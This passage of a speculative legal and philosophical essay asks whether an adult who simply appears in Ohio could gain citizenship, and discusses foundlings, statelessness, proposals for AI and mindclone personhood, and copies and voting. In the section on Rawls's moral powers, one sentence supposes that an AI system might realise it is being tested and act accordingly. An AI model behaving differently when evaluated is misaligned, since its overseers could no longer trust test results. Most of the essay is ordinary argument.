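Ines cannot claim citizenship by descent. The U.S. Code (2023) extends citizenship to various people born abroad, but only through their parents. In one case, a parent who is a citizen must have spent a continuous year in the United States or its outlying possessions before the birth. An adopted person might find such a parent by searching the archives, but Ines has no parents to find.

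Naturalisation looks more promising, since it depends mainly on what applicants do after they arrive. Applicants for American citizenship normally need five years as a permanent resident, good character, some English and some knowledge of the country's history and government. Ines could meet these requirements if she could first become a permanent resident. But most immigrants qualify for permanent residence through a relative, an employer or a lottery, and many visas count against a quota for the applicant's country of birth. Refugees usually have to fear persecution in their country of nationality or the country where they last lived, and Ines has neither.

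American law also treats a noncitizen who is in the country but was never admitted as though she were still asking to come in. Ines never crossed a border, but nobody admitted her either. If the government ordered her removal, it would have nowhere to send her, and the Supreme Court held in *Clark v. Martinez* (2005) that immigration law doesn't allow officials to detain people in that position indefinitely. So she might live in Ohio for decades without being able to apply for citizenship, unless Congress passed a private law for her, as it has for some individual immigrants.

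### Does appearing somewhere count as being born there?

Being born on the territory would spare Ines all this. The Fourteenth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution, ratified in 1868, makes citizens of all persons "born or naturalized in the United States" and subject to its jurisdiction. In January 2025 President Trump signed an order denying citizenship to children born to mothers who were in the country unlawfully or temporarily, unless the father was a citizen or permanent resident. The U.S. Supreme Court found the order unconstitutional in *Trump v. Barbara* on 30 June 2026.

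Chief Justice Roberts, writing for five justices, traced the American rule to English common law. The king owed protection to everyone born in his dominions, and they owed him allegiance in return. A foreign woman could arrive, give birth and leave with her baby the next day, and the baby would still be a British subject. The rule had a few exceptions, such as the children of ambassadors. Roberts pointed out that the Citizenship Clause doesn't contain the words "mother" and "father", because parents didn't matter.

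Justice Kavanaugh agreed that the order was unlawful, but only because it broke a statute, which he thought Congress could change. Three justices dissented. According to Just Security, Trump and others have since urged Congress to amend that statute. But a new statute couldn't override the majority's reading of the Constitution. A constitutional amendment could, but it would need the approval of two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Barbara* (2026).

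In the United States, having no parents doesn't disqualify Ines. Her claim depends on the word "born", and the reasons behind the rule favour her. According to a 1795 treatise that the U.S. Supreme Court cited, the children of foreigners owe a duty to the government under whose protection they "came into existence". If her field is in Ohio, Ines came into existence there, and she has been under American protection and bound by American law since nine o'clock. The dissenters' main concern doesn't apply to her either. Justice Alito would have limited the clause to children who owe allegiance only to the United States at birth, and Ines has never had a tie to any other country.

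But "born" ordinarily means born of a mother, and the treatise was about babies. Courts might extend the word to a baby who developed in an artificial womb, since it would be a newborn like any other and would come out at a definite time. That reasoning is harder to apply to a grown woman who didn't develop anywhere. The majority also praised the common-law rule for being easy to apply. If appearing counted as birth, anyone who had crossed the border unseen could claim to have appeared inside the country, and the rule would no longer be easy to apply.

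Other odd results would follow. If a teleported replica is a new person, as some theories of identity hold, a London accountant who teleported to New York would be replaced by an American. A company that could make adults could create a thousand new voters in a closely divided state just before an election. Counting their ages from the day they appeared could prevent this, because they would have to wait eighteen years to vote. That would be consistent, since an official who records Monday as Ines's date of birth can't easily record her age as twenty-five. But she would then legally be a child until her body was forty-three.

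A court would therefore probably hold that Ines wasn't born in Ohio, even though nearly every reason for giving citizenship to babies born there applies to her.

### Foundlings

The real people most like Ines are foundlings, babies who are found and whose parents can't be identified. In SCOTUSblog's *Birthright citizenship*, written while *Trump v. Barbara* was pending, Akhil and Vikram Amar quote an 1866 speech by Conrad Baker, the acting governor of Indiana. Baker told his audience that a foundling left on their doorstep would be as much an American citizen as the president.

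Usually nobody can prove where a foundling was born, so the law presumes a birthplace. Under the U.S. Code, a person of unknown parentage found in the United States before the age of five is a citizen, unless someone shows before the person turns twenty-one that they were born elsewhere. A German law of 1913, which the SCOTUSblog article also quotes, presumed instead that a foundling was the child of a citizen. Citizenship depended on birthplace in the United States and on parentage in Germany, so each country presumed the fact its own rule required.

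Article 2 of the 1961 Convention on the Reduction of Statelessness, a United Nations treaty, combines the two presumptions. Unless there is proof to the contrary, a foundling found in a member state counts as having been born there to parents who were its nationals. Anyone who wants to deny the child's nationality has to produce evidence, such as a record from a hospital across the border. The UN refugee agency advises that the rule should cover at least all children too young to say reliably who their parents are or where they were born, and that a foundling should lose the nationality only if the child turns out to have another one. The United States hasn't joined the treaty.

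The best-known court case on foundlings is *Poe-Llamanzares v. COMELEC*, which the Supreme Court of the Philippines decided in March 2016. In September 1968 a man found a newborn girl in a church in Iloilo. Two film stars adopted the girl, Grace Poe, who later became a senator and ran for president. Only natural-born citizens may be president, and the constitution in force in 1968 based citizenship at birth on descent. The Commission on Elections (COMELEC) cancelled her candidacy, partly because she couldn't show that either of her biological parents was Filipino.

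The court restored her candidacy by nine votes to six. It held that her opponents had to prove that her parents were foreign, and that being a foundling didn't shift this burden to her. It then considered how likely her parents were to be Filipino. Government figures showed that more than 99.8% of children born in the country between 1965 and 1975 were Filipino. The court added that she had typical Filipino features and had been left in a Catholic church in a Filipino town.

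The majority also looked at the debates of the convention that drafted the 1935 constitution. One delegate had proposed mentioning children of unknown parents, and the court concluded that the other delegates left them out because there were so few, not to exclude them. Philippine adoption law already treated foundlings as Filipinos. The court also considered the presumption in favour of foundlings a generally accepted principle of international law, although the Philippines hadn't yet joined the 1961 Convention.

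The statistics are persuasive evidence about Poe's parents. The argument from her features is less attractive, because it would give a weaker claim to a baby from the same church who looked Norwegian. The presumption about parents in Article 2 avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a baby's appearance.

All of these arguments help a foundling because she certainly had parents and a birthplace. The law fills in the details with a guess that is usually right. If it is wrong, another guess would have been right, and the child may turn out to be a citizen of another country. Every such guess is wrong for Ines. She had no parents, so the chance that they were American is zero rather than 99.8%.

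This makes her position depend on what other people know. If the accident had produced a baby in that church in 1968 and nobody had seen it happen, the baby could have had Poe's career, and the court's reasoning would have applied equally well. If a security camera had recorded the baby forming, her opponents could have proved that she had no Filipino parents, which on a strict reading of Article 2 would rebut the presumption. But the treaty is meant to prevent statelessness, and under the guidance she would keep her nationality because she has no other. The second approach is better, since proof that she never had parents is no reason to send her to another country.

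Ines formed as an adult, so rules about small children ought not to cover her, and the American rule for foundlings would be little help to her. A lawyer could argue that it applies because it covers any "person" found before the age of five, and she was an hour old when the farmer found her. But evidence that she had existed for only an hour would also show that she formed in a field and wasn't born in the ordinary sense. If the lawyer replied that forming in an Ohio field is a kind of birth, she would be a citizen under the Fourteenth Amendment and wouldn't need the foundling rule.

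Adults of unknown origin get much less help. In 2004 staff at a restaurant in Georgia found a man unconscious, and when he woke he couldn't remember who he was. He called himself Benjaman Kyle. For years he had trouble finding regular work because he didn't know his Social Security number and couldn't get a new one. In 2015 genetic genealogists identified him by tracing his relatives through his DNA. Officials had good reason to believe he already had a number, and he did. They would wrongly assume the same about Ines.

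A legislature could deem Ines to have been born in Ohio, where she appeared. The law already uses fictions of this kind. The U.S. Supreme Court notes that the common law treated ambassadors as though they had never left their own country, which is why their children weren't citizens of the place where they were born. But deeming Ines born in Ohio would be a decision to admit her, and the legislature would need a reason other than a fact about her birth.

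### Statelessness

Ines is stateless until some state accepts her as a national. The 1954 Convention relating to the Status of Stateless Persons defines a stateless person as someone whom no state considers its national under its own law. Ines fits this definition from her first minute because it doesn't require her to have a past. If she appears in a country that has joined the treaty, that country should give her identity papers and, as far as possible, make it easier for her to naturalise.

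The 1961 Convention goes further and requires its members to give their nationality to people born on their territory who would otherwise be stateless. This rule also depends on birth, so it doesn't help Ines.

Governments accused of making people stateless often reply that those people can get citizenship elsewhere. Martínez describes in *The Racialised Non-Being of Non-Citizens* how the Dominican Republic, over three decades, excluded the children of immigrants without legal status from citizenship by birth. Most of these children were of Haitian ancestry. The government insists that nobody is stateless as a result, because they can claim citizenship in their parents' countries, but researchers have found tens of thousands of people left either stateless or with fewer rights. A government couldn't make that argument about Ines, because she has no parents whose country could take her.

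### Creating a legal person and recognising one

Ines needs some legal standing before she can apply for anything, and the law gives standing in two ways. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, distinguish *fictional* persons, such as companies, from non-fictional or *natural* persons, such as human beings. Fictional persons are real, as money is, but the law creates them, whereas it only recognises natural persons.

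A company stops existing if a registrar strikes it off the register and nobody has it restored, but Ines would still exist if a registrar cancelled her identity card. By this test, rivers with legal personhood are a special case of fictional persons. A legislature can't abolish a river by passing a law, so Alexander and colleagues think the legal person is an organisation with rights and duties concerning the river.

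States recognise natural persons by giving them a *legal identity*. In the United Nations definition that Alexander and colleagues quote, this consists of basic characteristics such as name, sex, and place and date of birth, and is normally conferred by registering the birth. The definition also lets a legally recognised authority confer legal identity on someone whose birth nobody registered. An official could sensibly use this power for Ines, writing "found" in place of "born".

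Ines needs the state to recognise her, and a company set up to look after her affairs would be a poor substitute. Ines Ltd could own a house, sign contracts and sue people who broke them. But if someone locked Ines in a barn, the company's rights wouldn't get her out, because they don't belong to her. The company also couldn't vote or marry on her behalf, and the state could dissolve it.

Alexander and colleagues apply the distinction to artificial intelligence. The law treats every AI system today as an object. They think this is adequate for now, but argue that it could make the law incoherent if future systems become more like people. For example, owners may want to marry their companion robots, free them or leave them money, and the law allows none of this with an object. Fictional personhood, which companies have, would solve some of these problems, such as inheritance, but it wouldn't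 protect the system itself. They tentatively conclude that recognizing some advanced systems as natural persons would fit best with the rest of the law.

Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, respond to the worry that nobody could then switch off a dangerous system. They argue that suspending a system while saving its weights and current state is very different from deleting it. They compare suspension to quarantine, pre-trial detention and involuntary commitment, which governments already impose on human beings, subject to legal safeguards. They don't claim that any present system qualifies as a natural person or recommend building one that would.

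The same safeguards would protect Ines. If officials isolated her for fear of infection, they would have to review the decision and release her when the danger had passed, as they would with a returning traveller.

Alexander and Simon write that natural persons "are not created by governments, but are born". Ines was not born, but no government created her either. The second fact matters more, because their point is that a state can't unmake what it didn't make, and it puts her with the natural persons.

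### Rothblatt's proposals for digital people

Anyone who wants to register people with strange origins needs a procedure, and the American lawyer and entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt has proposed several. In *What If the Mindware Is Buggy* (2010), Rothblatt discusses *mindclones*, conscious software copies of living people. Every such being would get a birth certificate when it became conscious. To share its original's legal identity, it would then have to satisfy a government agency in up to three ways:

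1. The original swears that the copy has shown the same personality, memories and values for at least a year, and accepts liability for whatever it does.
2. The copy shows that the data and software used to make it met official standards.
3. If the agency requires it, psychologists who have spent at least a year with both of them confirm that they share one identity.

The oath is the best part of this proposal. The original voluntarily takes on the copy's debts, as a parent might guarantee a daughter's loan, so nobody has to settle whether the copy is really the original. If Nadia had sworn such an oath about her copy, the bank would know whom to pursue.

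The proposal has a much worse consequence. Since the original and the mindclone are legally one being, Rothblatt thinks the original may painlessly end a mindclone that malfunctions badly enough without committing murder, even though ending a digital being who had failed the tests would be murder. Rothblatt admits that this seems ironic and compares it to the way societies treat suicide and infanticide differently. But people who kill themselves end their own lives, while a mindclone might be begging its original not to kill it. The oath that can make Nadia pay for her copy's car can't also give her the right to kill a copy who wants to live.

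Rothblatt (2012) proposes in *The Legal Status of Multiple Revived Versions of a Person* that one version of a person could go to court for a separate legal identity, on the model of no-fault divorce, if psychologists certified that it had become different enough. The new person would get a birth certificate or perhaps a "beingness certificate". This is only a partial remedy, because it would help only a mindclone that had a year to grow apart from its original and enough warning to hire a lawyer.

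Nobody could swear an oath for a digital being that copies no one. In *What If the Mindware Is Buggy*, the maker of such a being has the duties of a parent until the being qualifies as an adult, which may require the opinions of up to three psychologists. If its maker abandons it, it becomes a ward of the government. Under a similar rule, Ines would start as a ward because she has no maker. Somebody would at least be responsible for housing her, though wardship would be humiliating for a competent woman if it lasted long.

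Rothblatt (2009) suggests treating new digital beings as immigrants who have come from "another conceptual space". They could live, work and save money, and would have a right to due process. Those who wanted citizenship could earn it by showing over time that they could live as citizens do. This suits Ines in many ways, because she is a newcomer who needs time to find a job and get to know people. The comparison is weaker at the start, because immigrants usually arrive with a nationality and can often go home if a country refuses them.

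The same lecture describes a quicker route, in which a judge orders the registrar to issue a digital being a birth certificate listing its father and mother as unknown. Rothblatt thinks the registrar would have to obey, and that the being would then be a natural-born American citizen. Registrars do follow such orders, for example when they replace a birth mother's name with an adoptive mother's. But a birth certificate is evidence of a birth and can't make one happen, just as a probate court couldn't make Moses Scott dead by declaring him dead. If a being wasn't "born" within the meaning of the Fourteenth Amendment, the government could dispute its citizenship despite the certificate.

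For Ines, "mother unknown" would also be misleading, because it would suggest that someone should keep looking. "None" would be accurate and would save her from explaining every few years why the search had failed.

Rothblatt also considers corporate personhood, which could protect a maker from liability. If Victor Frankenstein had worked for a company called FrankenCorp, the company would generally have been liable for the monster's actions. This would help Frankenstein but do little for the monster, whose chief complaint was that his maker had abandoned him.

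### State laws against AI personhood

According to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*, legislators in twelve American states have introduced bills since 2022 that deny AI systems consciousness or legal personhood or contain related provisions. Their main motives are religious belief, child safety and a wish to keep human beings accountable for harm. So far the states that have legislated on personhood have denied it, whereas Rothblatt expected progressive states to compete for digital people by offering it.

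| State | Position |
|---|---|
| Idaho | Law enacted in 2022 |
| North Dakota | Law enacted in 2023 |
| Utah | Law enacted in 2024 |
| Tennessee | Both chambers passed a bill in April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | The House passed a bill by 94 to 2 in March 2026 |
| Ohio, South Carolina, Washington, Missouri | Bills pending in June 2026 |
| Kentucky | A representative announced a bill in September 2026 |

The dates for Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Oklahoma and the list of pending bills come from The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). It still listed Tennessee's bill as pending in late June, but AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) reported that the bill went to the governor on 15 April and was still unsigned on 26 April, and *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* counts it among four that have passed. James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure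 AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026) reports that the Kentucky bill would also prevent people from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability.

A later legislature can repeal laws of this kind, so The Regulatory Review slightly overstates its objection that they settle the question permanently. A better objection is that some of these bills declare that AI systems aren't conscious, which is a factual claim that a vote can't make true. Denying AI systems personhood, by contrast, doesn't require a theory of consciousness, because a legislature can reasonably decide without one that a company must pay for the damage its software does.

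The wording also matters. Idaho's statute, reprinted in *Idaho Legislation*, provides that AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" shall not be *granted* personhood. States grant personhood to companies, but if Alexander and colleagues are right, they recognise rather than grant the personhood of natural persons. Idaho's ban would then leave open whether some future system could be a natural person without any grant, although an Idaho judge would probably give this distinction little weight. Tennessee's bill is harder to get around because it excludes AI systems from the definition of "natural person".

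None of these laws is aimed at Ines, who is made of flesh and blood. But Idaho's statute denies personhood to nonhuman animals, and a lawyer who wanted to exclude her could argue that she is one, based on the biologists' view that a species is a lineage. A judge should reject this argument, because the legislators had chimpanzees and dogs in mind, and a woman who can instruct her own lawyer is a human being in the ordinary sense.

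Even if the lawyer won, Idaho couldn't decide whether Ines was an American citizen, because citizenship is a federal matter. Idaho would clearly deny personhood to a digital version of Ines, and a federal court would then have to decide whether software can be a "person" before considering whether she had been born.

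## Moral grounds for admitting a being without a past as a citizen

No existing rule clearly makes Ines an American citizen, so she would probably have to ask Congress to make her one. Her moral status can't settle which country she should belong to. A legislator might agree that she is a person and that nobody may lock her in a barn, and still ask why she should become a citizen of the United States rather than Peru.

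A duty to provide citizenship also differs from a duty not to hurt someone. If one person refrains from hitting Ines, everyone else still has to. But she needs only one state to admit her, and once Peru has done so, the United States has much less reason to. Each state can therefore wait for another to act first. An argument for admitting her has to connect her with a particular state, or explain how to choose one when she has no connection with any.

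A case for making Ines a citizen also has to justify giving her two kinds of membership. *Citizens and States* (Hinchcliffe 2015) calls the rights to live and work in a territory *basic membership*, and the right to take part in governing it *democratic membership*. A permanent resident usually has most of the rights of basic membership but not democratic membership, and some arguments for admitting Ines support one kind better than the other.

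### Residence and a stake in the future

In *The Ethics of Immigration* (2013), the political theorist Joseph Carens argued that people become members of a society by living in it. They make friends, take jobs and send their children to school, and their moral claim to belong grows with time. He didn't want officials to measure anyone's friendships, so he treated length of residence as good enough evidence of these ties.

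The case of Robert Jovicic shows the appeal of this view. He arrived in Australia at the age of two and lived there for about 36 years without becoming a citizen. In 2004, after he had been repeatedly convicted of crimes related to his drug use, the government deported him to Serbia, where he knew nobody and couldn't speak the language. Many Australians thought he was their responsibility despite his convictions, and the public outcry eventually forced the government to help him return.

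Residence gives Ines almost no claim to citizenship on her first day, when she has known one farmer for an hour. After ten years in an Ohio village it gives her a strong one, and her lack of a birthplace doesn't weaken it. But she needs help most at the start, when her claim is weakest. A government could also prevent her from ever acquiring a claim by moving her to a different hostel every few months.

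Under Rainer Bauböck's theory of stakeholder citizenship, a person's future counts as well as their past. Bauböck argues that people have a claim to membership if their freedom and well-being depend on how well a particular political community governs itself. The theory suits Ines, who has no past but may have fifty years ahead of her. If she spends them in Ohio, its hospitals and courts will matter to her as much as to anyone born there.

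But on her first day, whether her future lies in Ohio depends on whether the authorities let her stay, which is what she is asking them to decide. After ten years she clearly has a stake there, and she could keep it while working in Norway for a few years if she meant to come back.

The usual objection is that too many people have a stake. A grandmother in Mexico may live on money her son sends from Ohio, and a rice farmer in Bangladesh may lose his land partly because of American emissions. Bauböck answers that a person's life has to be bound up with the community over time, not just affected by the state's decisions. This limit is sensible, but it makes his verdict on Ines almost the same as Carens's.

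### Being subject to the laws

A democratic vote can't settle who should be allowed to vote, because somebody must first decide who takes part in it. One solution is to include everyone who has to obey the laws. Governments claim the right to coerce these people, and coercion is easier to justify to people who have a say in it.

Ines has had to obey Ohio law since nine o'clock, when she was trespassing, so this principle supports admitting her as a citizen on her first day. The case is no stronger after ten years, unless we count how long she has lived under the law.

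The principle that people bound by a country's laws should have a say in them seems to cover tourists too. A Peruvian visiting Ohio has to obey its traffic laws, but few people think she should vote for governor. The natural reply is that she can go home to a country where she does have a vote. If the principle covers only people who have no such country to go to, it fits Ines better than it fits most immigrants.

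Even with this reply, the principle supports democratic membership but not basic membership, because a state can stop subjecting someone to its laws by expelling her. If Peru offered to take Ines, Ohio could send her there without denying a vote to anyone who still lived under its laws.

### The right to have rights

Hannah Arendt fled Nazi Germany and was stateless for more than a decade. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), she argued that supposedly universal human rights gave little protection to people who had lost their citizenship, because no government was responsible for enforcing those rights. They first needed a "right to have rights", which meant a place in a political community where their opinions and actions counted.

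Pala (2026), in *The Naturalization of the Vulnerable*, develops this idea using the republican tradition in philosophy, which has nothing to do with the American party. For republicans, freedom is *nondomination*, or not living at another's mercy. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes all day, but he isn't free, because the master could change his mind. In outline, the argument is:

1. A person is free only if her basic rights are secure and she has some control over those who enforce them.
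2. In a world of separate states, only citizens have both.
3. Everyone has a human right to the minimum conditions of freedom.

So everyone has a human right to be a citizen somewhere.

Pala thinks that states owe citizenship to people who have none, people whose citizenship is useless to them, people at risk of persecution, and some who are citizens only of a country to which they have no real connection. Ines belongs to the first group from her first minute. She doesn't need friends, savings or a record of good behaviour to qualify. If no state has admitted her after ten years, her claim is just as good, even if she has lived comfortably as a permanent resident, because governments can deport permanent residents, as happened to Jovicic.

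The second premise is too strong as stated. A permanent resident of Canada probably has less to fear from officials than a citizen of many other countries, and citizens can lose their status too. Pala's own opening example is Shamima Begum, whose citizenship Britain revoked in 2019. But the difference between citizens and residents still matters a great deal to Ines, even if it isn't absolute. A Dane who loses the right to live in Canada can go back to Denmark, while Ines has no other country to go to.

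A more serious objection is that a right needs somebody who has to honour it. Other human rights are mainly claims against a person's own state. The people who hold this one have no state, so Pala directs it at all capable states together, but "the international community" can't issue a passport. Pala replies that its member states can, and that the right is also a demand for new institutions. Pala proposes that states form a very limited federal union with the power to assign each of them a fair quota of stateless people. The quotas could depend on national wealth, population and the number of stateless people already there, and the stateless would have their own assembly with voting rights.

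That is a good answer to who should decide in the long run, but no such union exists, and Ines needs shelter now. Until one exists, the other grounds can help identify which state should admit her. Some state must admit her because she needs protection. If she is in Ohio, the United States is the obvious candidate because she already lives under its laws and forms more ties there every month.

A quota could also damage those ties. Pala imagines that Turkey protects its Syrian refugees well but can't naturalise them all, so many have to move to Germany or France. Pala accepts that breaking up their community would be a serious loss, but thinks secure citizenship matters more. It would be perverse to make Ines move to Portugal after ten years in the village, just because the United States had filled its quota and Portugal hadn't. Pala also mentions letting one country naturalise people while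 another pays the costs. That is a better solution here, because Portugal could send money and Ines could stay where she is.

### At sea, or between two states

Suppose instead that Ines forms in the middle of the Atlantic, and a Panamanian freighter picks her up on its way to Rotterdam. She has never lived in any country, and no country's future matters to her more than another's. The 1961 Convention on statelessness treats a birth on a ship as a birth in the country whose flag the ship flies, but she formed in the water, and it is doubtful that she was born at all. Panamanian law applies to her on board, but that is a weak reason for her to spend her life in Panama.

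Pala usefully distinguishes admission from naturalisation. The state the being reaches must let her in because her human rights are in danger. Which state should make her a citizen is a separate question that governments can argue about later. So the Dutch authorities owe her admission when the ship docks, even if it turns out that Canada should naturalise her.

Without such a rule, rescuers suffer for other people's disagreements. In August 2001 the Norwegian freighter *Tampa* rescued more than 400 people from a sinking boat near Christmas Island. Australia refused to let them land there, and Nauru and New Zealand eventually took them. The captain had done his duty and was then stuck outside a port with a crowded deck. If ports may refuse people like Ines, the next captain has a reason not to rescue people in distress.

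Ines might also appear on a bridge between two countries, each of which says the other should take her. Begum's position is similar. Britain said she had a claim to Bangladeshi citizenship through her mother, Bangladesh denied it, and she was left stateless in a refugee camp in Syria. But if two people on a riverbank both have ropes, neither may let a woman drown because the other could save her. Each country therefore owes Ines admission until the other has let her in.

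Begum had a much stronger claim to citizenship in Britain than in Bangladesh, since she was born in Britain and left at fifteen. Ines's claims on the two countries in her case are equal. They could toss a coin, or hold a lottery that favors the smaller country if the larger one could more easily take her. Pala also thinks that states should consider a stateless person's preference, even though it doesn't give her a right to choose. Since the countries have no better reason for deciding, they should ask Ines which she prefers before tossing a coin.

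### The two moral powers

A legislator might wonder whether someone who never had a childhood is the kind of being that can be a citizen. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls held that having two moral powers is necessary and sufficient for counting as a full and equal member of society. The first is a sense of justice, which lets people keep to fair terms even when they would gain by breaking them. The second is a view of what makes life worth living, which gives them something to gain from cooperating.

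Ines shows both of Rawls's moral powers on her first day. She returns the farmer's coat when she could have sold it, which shows a sense of justice, and she wants to find work and go to Mass, which shows a conception of the good. After ten years there will be more evidence of these powers, but she won't be more of an equal, because Rawls required them only to a minimum degree.

Someone could object that Ines's values aren't her own, because an accident put them in her head. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer a similar objection about AI systems, which get their values from training. Upbringing and schooling shape human values too, and people can still revise them. Ines may go to Mass because she remembers a Catholic childhood, but she can stop going if she loses her faith.

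Ines would have the two powers anywhere, so one of the other grounds has to determine which state should admit her. But because she has them, her origin is no reason to exclude her. If Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are right that neither power requires sentience, the same goes for a being that feels nothing.

The sense of justice looks like the harder power for such a being to have, because Rawls wanted citizens to act *from* principles of justice and not merely in accordance with them. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only when an inspector is watching acts in accordance with honesty but not from it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think Rawls was really worried about stability, since people who cooperate only when it pays will stop when the balance of power changes. On this reading, the commitment has to last under other conditions, but it doesn't have to involve a particular inner feeling.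 Researchers could test this by placing a system sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority in simulated votes, though a clever system might realise it was being tested.

For the second power, they describe an artist who is devoted to her work and doesn't care whether she is happy. Her view of a good life doesn't include feelings, and Rawls would have no reason to reject it. An AI system could similarly aim at scientific discovery, and income or a free choice of occupation would help it succeed.

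Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also argue from fairness. Suppose unfeeling systems have worked beside us for years, kept the rules and helped to produce our wealth. When it is time to share that wealth, we tell them they get nothing because they lack experiences. They could never earn a share, whatever they did or said. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar deny that these are terms of cooperation at all. They don't think any present system has the two powers.

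### Can anything matter to a being that feels nothing?

The strongest objection to separating citizenship from sentience is that citizenship protects people because their lives can go well or badly for them. A system that feels nothing doesn't seem to be harmed by losing its research budget, but the votes and money it receives come at the expense of people who can suffer. Suppose a town has fifty people and sixty unfeeling systems, and a drought leaves enough water for drinking or for cooling the computers, but not both. If everyone votes for their own side, the systems win, the people go thirsty, and, according to this objection, nobody benefits.

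Howells-Whitaker and Lazar could reply that a system with a sense of justice wouldn't vote that way. But it would need a reason to put the people's thirst ahead of its own projects, and the obvious reason is that thirst hurts. Rawls could say that citizens need water to function as citizens, but the computers also need it to function, so that reason doesn't favour the people.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar give several direct replies to the objection. One is that a liberal state shouldn't take sides between theories of welfare, so it can't rule out those based on desires or projects instead of feelings. Another is that it would be overbearing to tell an agent that its own chosen goals can't be good for it. This second reply assumes that the agent has a life that can go well or badly, which is what the objector doubts. Telling a nun that prayer does her no good is overbearing because she does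 have such a life.

They also imagine an upgrade that gives an unfeeling system the faint sentience of a shrimp. They argue that it would be strange if such a tiny change turned something with the standing of a chair into a full citizen. But a small change can matter a great deal when it supplies the last thing required, just as a signature that takes two seconds can make a contract binding.

Their best argument that feeling is irrelevant to citizenship is that a government demanding proof of feeling would have to inspect people's inner lives, and its own officials couldn't pass the test. This is an excellent reason not to make Ines prove that she feels anything, but it doesn't show that feeling is irrelevant. A court has to acquit a man if nobody can prove he committed the crime, but whether he committed it doesn't depend on the proof. A government could presume that any being with the two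 powers has feelings and still believe that feelings are part of what makes citizenship worth having. A system that everyone knows to feel nothing may exist only in philosophers' examples.

### Copies and votes

Even people who accept artificial citizens may balk at their number. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that "one person, one vote" requires us to be able to count persons, which is hard if a person can split into many copies and merge them again. They would therefore rethink the rules of political life rather than simply extend the present ones to artificial persons.

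The problem already arises with human copies. Suppose a village of 100 voters is deciding whether to build a racetrack, with 40 in favour and 60 against. Nadia wants the racetrack and has a copying machine. If F people are in favour and A against, the number of like-minded copies she needs is

A − F + 1 = 60 − 40 + 1 = 21.

The racetrack then wins by 61 votes to 60. If each copy costs £10,000, she has bought the result for £210,000. Her opponents could make copies too, and the side with more money would win.

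Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, conclude that a society where people can manufacture loyal voters in bulk has two options. It can change the rule that everyone gets an equal vote, or it can control who makes new voters and how many. A contributor to the online discussion *ideas wanted democracy in an em world* sees the same choice between restricting copies and leaving a huge majority of them without votes.

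In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who creates duplicates might have to share their own voting power with them. Shulman and Bostrom also discuss permits and bonds, mainly to ensure that somebody can support the new minds. The table applies these remedies to the village, along with a proposal from their later paper to limit the political power of illegal copies.

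| Rule | Result, for and against | What each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| One vote each, no limits | 61–60 | A full vote |
| Creator shares her vote | 40–60 | One twenty-second of a vote |
| One permit per voter, used only by Nadia | 41–60 | A full vote |
| Bond of £50,000 per copy | 61–60, if Nadia can find £1.05 million | A full vote |
| No vote for illegal copies | 40–60 | Nothing |

Sharing a vote seems fair on the first morning, when all twenty-two women want the same thing, but much less fair ten years later, when one of them lives beside the track and can't sleep. She obeys the same laws as her neighbours and has as much at stake, but she has less than a twentieth of their say. She may remember agreeing to this before the copying, but unless she and Nadia are the same person, she didn't exist then.

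The rule also fails for people who are not copies of anyone. If a company makes a thousand adults from scratch, it has no vote to divide among them, so none of them would get a vote.

Permits treat existing copies as equals and put the burden on people who want to make more. But they don't fully protect the majority. If all forty supporters of the racetrack use their permits and none of the opponents do, the racetrack wins 80 to 60. A bond protects the majority even less, because it only raises the price of winning.

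Taking the vote away from illegal copies punishes them for what Nadia did. Bostrom and Shulman accept that such copies may have the same moral status as anyone else, but think the need to discourage mass copying could justify treating them differently. Similarly, many children born in breach of China's one-child policy couldn't get the household registration they needed for school and medical care. That was unjust to the children, and it would be better to fine or imprison Nadia.

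Shulman and Bostrom offer a good test for all these rules, which is whether we would accept them for humans with the same powers. They expect that societies would limit how often people could reproduce if anyone could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. Permits pass this test fairly well, but permanently giving some adults a fraction of a vote fails it, since we wouldn't do that to one of a hundred identical siblings.

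A waiting period could help where permits fall short. Every new adult, whether a copy or not, might have to live independently for five years before voting. By then the village would have decided about the racetrack, and some of the copies might have changed their minds. A patient creator could still plan ahead, so the village would need permits as well. But the copies would only have to wait, as immigrants do, before getting full votes.

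Ines would also have to wait, although nobody created her to win an election. Pala would object to leaving her right to stay to officials' discretion for five years. The answer is to give her a passport and a secure right to stay at once, and the vote later. Children already have this status, since a thirteen-year-old American is a citizen who cannot yet vote.

### Who answers for what a machine does

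In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), an address at the Vatican on 30 October, Pope Leo XIV warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility. According to Marcus (2026), in *Report from the Vatican*, the Pope also said that the future of AI depends on human choices, and that people have a responsibility to guide its uses and sometimes to reject them.

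Companies could realistically use software's legal personhood to avoid liability. If a company's software wrongly denied a thousand patients treatment, the company would gladly say that the software is a legal person and the patients should sue it. The software may have no money, so the patients would get nothing, and the managers who chose to use it would keep their jobs.

A legislature can give a being rights without releasing anyone else from liability. A newborn baby has legal rights and no legal duties. Employers often have to pay for harm their employees do at work, even though the employees are persons too. The law could make companies liable for their AI systems, whatever status the systems have, and require the companies to carry insurance. Bostrom and Shulman hold that an AI's creators have obligations towards it, and suggest that where threats of punishment can't deter a group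 of artificial minds, the law may have to direct sanctions at their creators.

The Pope could answer that companies would lobby for weaker rules as soon as they had someone else to blame, and he might well be right. That is a strong reason not to grant personhood to AI systems that have no claim to it, and he thinks none of them do. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar report that his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* describes AI systems as lacking consciousness and a moral conscience. But if a future system did have a claim, its maker's misconduct would be a poor reason to reject it, just as we wouldn't deny a child rights because her father might blame her for his crimes.

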